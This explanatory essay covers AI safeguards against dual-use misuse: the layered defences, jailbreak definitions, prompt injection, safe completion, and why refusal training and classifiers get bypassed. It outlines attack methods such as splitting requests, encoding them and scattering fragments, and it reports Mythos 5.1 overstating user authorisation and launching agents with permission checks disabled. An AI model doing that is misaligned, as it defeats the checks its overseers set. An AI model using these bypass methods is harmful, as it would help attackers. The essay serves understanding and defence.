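# Bypassing AI safeguards and the risk from dual-use capability

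## What a safeguard is and what counts as bypassing it

People use general-purpose AI models, mostly large language models, for many kinds of work, from drafting letters to repairing software. The most capable models can also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore release these models with safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a deployed model from helping with serious harm. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of using a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Deciding what safeguards should block is hard because many of the relevant skills are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

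Programmers every day give a model source code (the human-readable text of a program) and ask it to read the code and fix any flaws. To fix a flaw, the model must first find it, and an intruder could use the same information to attack the program. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, including Claude Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic described the jailbreak it believed had led to the order as essentially asking the model to read one codebase and fix it. Anthropic has since published a fairly detailed account of how Fable's safeguards work together, which makes Fable a convenient example, though the account is the company's own.

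### The layers a request passes through

Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard on Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls apply before the programmer types anything, because they determine which version of the model she gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, and everyone else uses Fable. These controls rely on what the company knows about the account holder and don't take into account what that person then asks.

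The next safeguard is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members include the largest developers, separates measures inside the model, such as this training, from measures in the system around it. This safeguard draws on the most context, since the model processes the code, the instructions and the whole conversation so far. But the model has no way to check a user's claims, so if the programmer says that the code is hers, it usually has to take her word for it.

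Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, gives figures for this layer with the outer ones switched off. Testers sent the model single, plainly harmful requests in seven languages. It responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) and to 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site. It refused none of the harmless test requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. The grading was strict, and some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail counted against the model. In longer conversations, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

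Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Fable 5.1 checks for cybersecurity risks in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second language model, and the results from both stages determine whether to block the conversation. Neither stage can establish who owns the programmer's code or what she will do with a list of its flaws, so Anthropic decides what to block by type of task. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form, because people who work from that form are more often attackers without access to the source.

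The same request from the programmer might have been blocked two months earlier, in July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic announced a new classifier against the reported technique and conceded that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Checking the answer, unlike checking the request, allows a safeguard to examine the text the model has produced. This matters when an innocent request leads to a dangerous reply, for instance if the model adds exploit code to prove that a flaw is real. Kumari reports in *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) that OpenAI is developing classifiers that track a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt the response. But a check on one answer cannot account for what the user has collected elsewhere. Testers from Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, obtained material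 from Fable 5.1 by splitting an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. According to the system card, they did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

When a classifier blocks the programmer's request, she still gets an answer. Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and on Fable 5 that model was Claude Opus 4.8. The rationale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), is that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic tells users when the switch happens. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the current version, Fable 5.2, also sends blocked requests to an earlier Opus model. Fallback makes a mistaken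 block less disruptive for the user, but it doesn't help when the classifier misses a harmful request, because it applies only to requests the classifier has blocked.

The last layer is monitoring, which looks for misuse after the model has responded and over a longer period. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring can also use slower tools that need more computation, and an earlier Anthropic safeguards plan paired real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones. A reviewer with a month of records might notice that the programmer's account has submitted code from forty unrelated companies, which no single request would reveal. The company can then close the account and improve its classifiers, but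 it cannot take back the answers she has already read or see what she does with another company's model.

### Two kinds of error, and why developers stack layers

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it allows a harmful one. If the programmer is fixing her own code and the classifier stops her, that is a false positive. If she has stolen the code and is looking for a way into the company that wrote it, and the classifier lets her continue, that is a false negative. For a given classifier, setting the threshold to block more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones.

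Safeguards can also hinder honest users. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO around Fable 5's launch that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. It is harder to say how common such cases are. Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure combines justified and mistaken blocks and includes users who never work on cybersecurity. The same caution applies to the company's claim, relayed by Mediasat, that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% less than Fable 5.1. Anthropic also uses "false positive" in two senses. Its July account of Fable's safeguards applies the term to any benign request that is blocked, while the September system card applies it only to blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic deliberately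 blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and these blocks are false positives only in the first sense. That broader sense is more useful here, since a user with a harmless request is denied an answer either way.

Every layer has some false negatives, so developers use several at once. This is called defence in depth, and it can be much stronger than any single layer because an attack has to defeat every layer in its path. In a hypothetical example, if three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their failures are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the failures probably aren't independent, because a disguise that gets a request past the classifier may well get it past the model too. The second layer then adds far less protection than it would if the failures were independent. This is a good reason to build layers that use different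 evidence, such as activations, finished text and a month of account history.

Defence in depth reduces false negatives partly by accepting more false positives, since any one layer is enough to block a harmless request. Three independent layers that each block one harmless request in a hundred will together block almost three in a hundred.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Most definitions of a jailbreak are broadly similar. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users to get past safety guardrails. Kumari reports that Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Anthropic treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms.

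Jailbreaks vary widely in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. For example, a bookshop's assistant might be allowed to discuss any detective novel but never to give away an ending. A customer who discovers that asking about the gardener's holiday plans in one particular novel gets the assistant to reveal the murderer has a narrow jailbreak, because the trick doesn't work for any other book. Another customer might find a paragraph that, pasted in front of any question, gets her the ending of any novel in the shop, which would be a universal jailbreak.

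Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak in different ways. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 defines it as any prompt, script or harness (software wrapped around the model) that lets a user interact with the model as if the safeguards were absent, which would mean success on nearly all requests. The company's earlier safeguards plan required detailed and accurate answers to only a majority of questions in a domain. The non-profit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, defines it as consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries but gives no number. A developer's report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model therefore means little unless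 readers know which definition the developer is using.

### What a bypass is not

Suppose that a stranger has planted a comment in the programmer's files, instructing any AI system that reads it to send her passwords elsewhere. If the model complies, the programmer is the victim and hasn't bypassed a safeguard. This is prompt injection, in which a third party's hidden instructions misdirect a model working for an honest user. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, has a separate benchmark for prompt injection, which covers malicious instructions embedded in external content. But 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which presents a scoring system for jailbreaks, uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A classifier trained to spot users seeking dangerous help will catch little when the user's request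 is honest. Limits on what the model may do without a person's approval help more.

People also mistake a leaked system prompt for a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and its cyber safeguards do not cover techniques for extracting them. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted an alleged internal system prompt, along with screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like bioweapons development. That objection is reasonable for the system prompt, but the standard it applies to the screenshots is stricter than the one in *Redeploying Fable 5*, which recognises "minor" jailbreaks that yield nothing dangerous. Anthropic is judging its own product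 and so has an interest in the stricter standard.

A model can bypass a safeguard even when no user is trying to defeat it. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and said the model was trying to finish the user's task. A control failed, as in a jailbreak, but stricter screening of users would not have prevented it because the fault lies in how the agent pursues its goals.

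There is also no bypass where there is no safeguard. A vetted security firm that gets help from Mythos within the terms of its licence has not jailbroken it, even if Fable would have blocked the same request. The same is true of anyone using a model whose developer never added a safeguard against the task. Such a model may well be dangerous, but that danger will not show up in a count of jailbreaks.

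One case is harder to judge. A student asks Fable how a well-known type of software flaw works, and the classifier, as its developer has set it, blocks the question. She rephrases it, and the model gives an answer she could have found in any textbook. This is literally a bypass, because the developer had set a safeguard to stop that answer and the student got it anyway. By the standard Anthropic gave SecurityWeek, it is not significant. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes security knowledge available in textbooks, so the original block looks like a false positive. But the rephrasing might also work on a question whose answer is in no textbook, and the harmless answer she received doesn't show whether it would.

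The rating framework that the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026 covers such cases without treating them as grave. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak that offers no improvement on existing tools scores zero for capability gain, though a zero does not mean that developers should ignore it. What people can find without a jailbreak also changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, and then again today, when every scanner detects it. Anthropic would rate the first jailbreak as serious and the second as informational, even though the model does the same thing both times. Whether the student has bypassed a safeguard therefore matters less than how serious her bypass is, which depends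 on what else the technique unblocks and what she could already have found without it.

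## Why help with coding and study overlaps with help for attackers

Almost every capability in computer security is dual use, meaning that it can serve beneficial or harmful ends depending on who uses it. Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use under some circumstances, so a developer can't decide what to block from the label alone. Researchers also apply the term to single requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls a request dual use when the user's intent is neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. Under this definition, a request to scan a hospital's network for weak points is not dual use if the user says he plans to extort the hospital, even though network scanning is a dual-use capability.

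A short argument explains why dual use is a problem for safeguards:

1. Finding a flaw in order to fix it and finding it in order to exploit it begin with the same work.
2. What separates the two is who is asking, and with what authority.
3. The text of a request establishes neither of these.
4. Therefore no rule that looks only at the text can separate them.

If a programmer who owns some code and a thief who stole it type the same words and attach the same file, a rule that depends only on the words and the file must treat them alike. A better classifier would not help, because the two inputs are identical.

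A rule on text can still reflect the balance between the good of helping honest users and the harm of helping attackers. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a certain request are attackers, helping one attacker does extra harm *H*, and helping one honest user does good *B*. Answering everyone then does more good than harm only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. If one sender in a hundred is an attacker, *H* must be less than 99 times *B*. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but most of the decisions described below depend mainly on a judgment about one of them.

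### Testing the premises

The claim about shared work is right for the programmer's request, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about identifying vulnerabilities in general. The overlap continues after someone finds a flaw. Defenders sometimes write a working exploit to show a colleague that a flaw is real. Attackers, as Anthropic points out, sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or by studying a security patch. So the fix that the programmer publishes for her users also gives attackers a clue about how to attack copies that haven't been updated.

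The same claim is wrong for ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Nobody writes ransomware to repair a program. A company might want to rehearse an attack on its own backups, but it can do that without ransomware that would work on anyone else's systems. Here *B* is close to zero and *H* is large, so a developer can block the request without knowing who sent it. The amount of overlap varies, and a rule based on text works best where the overlap is small.

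Authority matters most in penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Without that permission, the same actions are a crime. But an employee who is authorised to scan his employer's servers and plans to sell what he finds is still an attacker. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy for users of Daybreak, its suite of security tools, covers this case by forbidding dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation granted. Adding intent makes the premise more accurate but the developer's task harder, since a company can check a contract but has no comparable way to check a motive.

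OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) observes that "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might ask almost word for word, could be the start of responsible patching or of an attack. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one. The phrasing therefore decided the outcome, and an attacker can choose how to phrase a request.

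A user's messages can still give a good reason to refuse him, such as when he writes that he wants to blow up a building. OpenAI's policy is to refuse in that case even if the information would otherwise be allowed. But harmless messages don't show that a user is honest, because an attacker can copy anything an honest user would write.

A monitor that reads more text has more evidence to judge by. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the gravest cyber risks are best assessed at the level of whole operations or campaigns rather than single actions. Its monitor for that model read prompts, answers and the model's use of tools. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard examples labelled by security experts, including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of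 the harmful or high-risk user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were in fact harmful or high-risk. It caught 88.8% of the harmful or high-risk answers, and only 24.1% of those flags were correct. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, and ordinary traffic is easier than this test set. But the company also warns that experts using the same definitions may disagree about edge cases, so even a careful human reader would find some cases hard to judge.

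### The four classes for Fable 5

In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists the four classes of task that its classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Class | Examples | Reason for the placement | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Much more useful to attackers than to defenders, overtly criminal, or extremely harmful | Block all of it |
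| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Everyday work for security professionals, but with high potential for harm | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Use tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
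| Benign | Debugging; certifications and education; reverse engineering of malware | Core defensive or IT work with little to no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques at the top of the table. For example, a security team has to try evading its own detection software to learn whether it works. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks. Penetration testing is also both useful and dangerous, but Anthropic places it one class lower because defenders gain more from it relative to attackers. Reasonable people could place several of these tasks differently, and Anthropic expects to move some.

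A task's risk level sometimes depends on the target as well as the technique. A scan of systems that anyone can reach over the internet counts as low-risk, but a security assessment of industrial control equipment, a telephone network's core or a payment system counts as high-risk. This fits the weighing of *B* against *H*, since a mistake about the user's identity does far more harm when the system controls a water supply.

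Anthropic's explanation of the high-risk class makes nearly the same argument as the one above. The company writes that the difference between the legitimate case and the harmful one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5's classifiers cannot distinguish the two, so Anthropic chose to block both.

### Flaws that other models also find

Vulnerability finding appears twice in the table. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find flaws that many other available models can find, but to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that others cannot easily find. The code and the request might look the same in both cases. The cases differ in the baseline, which is what an attacker could do without Fable 5.

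If several models would reveal a flaw, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can use another one, so the extra harm *H* from helping him is small. Helping the programmer gets her flaw fixed. She could also use another model, but she may not know there is a flaw to look for, and often wants flaws found in the course of other work, whereas the attacker has already decided to look. Refusing both therefore probably hurts defenders more than attackers.

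If only Fable 5 can find a flaw, an attacker who uses it gains something he could not get elsewhere. Anthropic blocks such searches and the automatic generation of exploits. The objection is that this also denies defenders the most valuable help, because they have no other way to find and fix those flaws. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities does more good than harm, and adds that the US government agrees. But that view concerns flaws that are reported to people who can repair them, so it supports giving such a model to trusted defenders more clearly than giving it to everyone, including people who would keep the flaws secret.

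The distinction is also hard to apply before the model responds. Nobody knows what flaws a program contains before looking, so a classifier that checks the programmer's request cannot predict whether the model will find a common mistake or one that every other tool would have missed. Developers can check afterwards by running other models on the same code. Anthropic did so for the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, and said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. During a live conversation, the classifier has to rely on cruder signs of difficulty. Fable 5.1's separate treatment of source code and compiled programs may partly serve as such a sign.

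### A student of security

Anthropic classes certifications and education as benign and exploit development as high-risk. But some penetration testing certifications require candidates to break into practice machines, so students preparing for them have to learn to develop exploits.

She first asks how a common type of flaw arises and how a famous past vulnerability worked, and both topics are on Anthropic's benign list. She then uploads a small practice program and asks where its flaw is. If the flaw is standard, as it usually is in teaching material, other models can find it too and the request is low-risk, though the safety margin might still catch it. Finally, she asks for a working exploit against the practice machine. Fable 5 should block that request, even though she is allowed to attack the machine and nobody could be harmed.

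A student can explain that her request is only an exercise, but someone who has copied a company's server onto his own computer to rehearse a real intrusion can say the same. The list itself is partly responsible for the difficulty, because "education" describes a purpose and "exploit development" describes an action, and one request can be both. Anthropic gives no explicit rule for such a conflict, but its safety margin implies that the action outweighs the stated purpose, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

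This choice is defensible for a model that can develop exploits against real systems, and the student probably doesn't lose much. Her request falls back to a less capable model, and practice machines tend to contain well-known flaws that don't require the strongest model. Someone learning to do original vulnerability research would lose more, because their exercises increasingly resemble the work Anthropic is trying to restrict.

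### A student of biology

A biology student moves towards the boundary more gradually. She first asks how cells copy DNA, then how the immune system recognises a virus and why vaccines work. Fable 5 is meant to answer educational questions like these since an August 2026 update narrowed its biology classifier. Then her course reaches virology, and she asks how laboratories produce a live vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology, along with toxicology and molecular design, among the fields in which Fable 5 sends requests to the less capable Claude Opus 5. The announcement again has no rule for a question like hers, which is both educational and about virology.

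Anthropic uses two examples to explain why beneficial and harmful work are so hard to separate: live vaccines and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to prevent. To develop captopril, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. The overlap in both cases goes further than in the programmer's, where she and the thief do the same work only until the search is over and she writes a patch while he writes an exploit. A vaccine maker has to produce the dangerous organism itself, and captopril is useful because it has a controlled form of the effect that makes the venom dangerous.

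Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme would have real training and could describe a plausible project, so her questions might look more professional than the student's. A classifier that allowed questions because they were fluent and expert would favour the people most able to use the answers.

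Anthropic therefore draws the line by field, which is simple but blocks a great deal of harmless study. The company justifies this by the size of *H*, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else and that misuse could be catastrophic. This argument is strong for detailed laboratory work but weak for the student's question, which any introductory textbook on vaccines would answer. Opus 5 can presumably explain vaccine production at her level, so fallback makes the mistake less serious, but it also means the block provides hardly any protection in her case. The block is useful for more advanced questions, where the difference in ability between the two models matters.

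### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI uses a similar set of classes. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex distinguishes low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, which it describes as a step beyond dual use. But the two companies classify some tasks differently. Anthropic lists credential theft under high-risk dual use, while OpenAI treats it as a harmful action. Anthropic calls the reverse engineering of malware benign, whereas OpenAI lists malware analysis among the main uses of Daybreak Blue, a level of access that users have to apply for. Both companies have strong reasons to get this right and know much the same about how attacks happen, yet they draw the boundary differently, so it is at least partly a matter of judgement.

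OpenAI has also changed how it treats the high-risk class as its models have changed. In February, anyone logged in to an account could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default. OpenAI monitored that use and asked people who did a lot of high-risk work to verify their identity. By September it had GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much more dangerous. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version can review code for security and patch it, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. That is close to Anthropic's limit for Fable 5, and the security student would be blocked at about the same point.

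OpenAI, however, uses more than the text of a request. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model. Two people who send Astra identical words can therefore receive different answers. This avoids the limits of a rule based only on text, because an account's history is information that the request doesn't contain. But OpenAI must then judge the person, and if it misjudges an honest researcher, the mistake will affect many of her requests instead of one.

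### Answering in general terms

Under both companies' classes, the main decision is whether to help. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues proposed training models to decide how much to say instead. Under their method, called safe completion, a model can answer a harmless request fully, answer a riskier one in general terms without usable detail, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. The test is whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate harm, that is, materially lower the barrier to it. For instance, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not instructions.

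During training, each answer receives a score for safety, *s*, and a score for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

As an illustration, a detailed and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so earn nothing. A perfectly safe bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness would earn 0.1, while an equally safe general explanation that scores 0.6 would earn 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that is still safe. Useful alternatives also count towards the helpfulness score *h*, which gives the model an incentive to explain a refusal. When the researchers asked GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained this way, the neutral version of the firework question, it withheld the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

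The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. To isolate its effect, they trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. In a separate comparison, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%.

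On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was no safer than its counterpart, but it was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This difference can't all be credited to the training method, because GPT-5 was also a newer, more capable model that differed from o3 in many other ways. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point in the matched comparison, but this large gain may partly reflect the scoring. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition, so a model can gain a point just by adding some safety advice.

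OpenAI still uses the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure of how the model handles difficult requests, and also reports needless refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), from other researchers, proposes a compromise that leaves the boundary of refusal unchanged but tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

The argument about text still applies to safe completion, because the model still can't distinguish an honest user from an attacker. It gives both the same answer, which is meant to do little harm if an attacker receives it. This works well for the biology student, who wants to understand how a live vaccine is made and has no laboratory to make one in. It works less well for a professional, whose job depends on the detail that the answer omits. In software there may be no useful middle option, because a penetration tester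 needs working code rather than a general explanation of the exploit.

General answers can also help attackers when combined. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex warns that attackers might get some help from low-risk answers by splitting a campaign into small steps, much as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1. The card describes this risk as under-studied.

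## Why safeguards can be bypassed

Refusals and safe completions both depend on training that shapes how a model responds. That training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a user who bypasses it can still reach that knowledge. Developers have responded by adding defences outside the model and, more recently, by changing what the model learns in the first place. Each approach has stopped many attacks but still has gaps.

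### Refusal training leaves the ability in place

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in the process it picks up subjects such as chemistry and programming. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. This later stage changes what the model tends to do much more than what it can do, and the best evidence is how quickly the suppressed behaviour returns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports from earlier research that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably need much longer to relearn it.

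The usual explanation of why refusal training fails comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and these aims usually agree. But a user can add harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would violate, so the model can refuse only by going against the rest of its training. A stated purpose can have a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of educational or research use among the framings that strengthen a model's tendency to be helpful.

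The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual form that its safety training never included. It then answers as though no rule applied. Wei and colleagues saw this when they compared two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand harmful requests in an encoded form. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third, so its greater ability created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have.

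To test their account, the researchers tried 30 kinds of attack on models of the time, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. Yet for every request, at least one attack worked on each model. One attack, which relied on instructions about the form of the answer, got GPT-4 to answer 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed those instructions, GPT-4 answered none, as expected if competing objectives were the cause. The researchers counted any on-topic answer, however inaccurate, so these figures are weak evidence of how much real help an attacker would have got. They also had no access to the models' training, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls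 the account a hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

The obvious defence is to train the model on attacks that worked, which helps against those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other methods still worked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that in early experiments such training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code.

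Wei and colleagues also doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. A developer can broaden the safety training as the model grows, which weakens the point about abilities, but the developer would have to know about each new ability before an attacker found it.

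### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's main answer was to stop relying on the model alone. Sharma and colleagues put separate classifiers around it and trained them in four steps:

1. They write a constitution, a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
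2. A language model without refusal training writes example questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in known styles of jailbreak. Another model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on all this, plus a large stock of ordinary harmless text. One checks what the user sends. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, and can stop it partway.

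This design removes one of the two causes of failure, because a classifier has no helpfulness training that a user could set against its safety training. It can still encounter forms of text that its training examples didn't cover, which is why the third step is so important. The constitution also makes the system easy to update, because the researchers can add a rule and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

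Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the attacks. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all of that participant's reports. Some of the best scores came from exploiting the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to include the graded points.

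Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project involves many steps. Suppose an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of his questions, the rate their best red teamer achieved. If a project has ten independent steps and each needs such an answer, his chance of completing it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher because a real attacker could retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, but an unreliable bypass is still much less useful than a reliable one.

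The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's consumer site. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with refusal training alone. These are good results, but the researchers tested the improved version only with automated attacks, and the thousands of hours of human effort went into attacking the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on this first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

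### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

The first classifiers checked the question and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In one, the user scatters fragments of a harmful request through a long and otherwise innocent text, and the model puts them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that only someone who has seen the question can interpret it. The classifier that checks the answer misses the harm because it doesn't have the question.

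Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of everything the user sent. Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack both the old design and the new one. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The red teamers found 13 such bypasses of the old design in 695,000 attempts and two of the exchange classifier in 226,000, which is about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One bypass of the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

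An exchange classifier can put parts together only within one conversation. If a user spreads them over several conversations, each conversation may look harmless, as in the attack that Trajectory Labs divided into defensive and educational requests. Monitoring an account's history, as Anthropic does for Fable, helps, but less if the user has several accounts.

### Classifiers that miss what the model can read

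Exchange classifiers take 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair because a larger model has to read the answers. A smaller model would need less compute but would interpret them less well. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that if the main model can decode a disguised request and the classifier can't, the classifier cannot recognize the request as harmful. They concluded that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the models they protect, and called this safety-capability parity. Sharma and colleagues later found some support for it when they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and robustness rose consistently with size.

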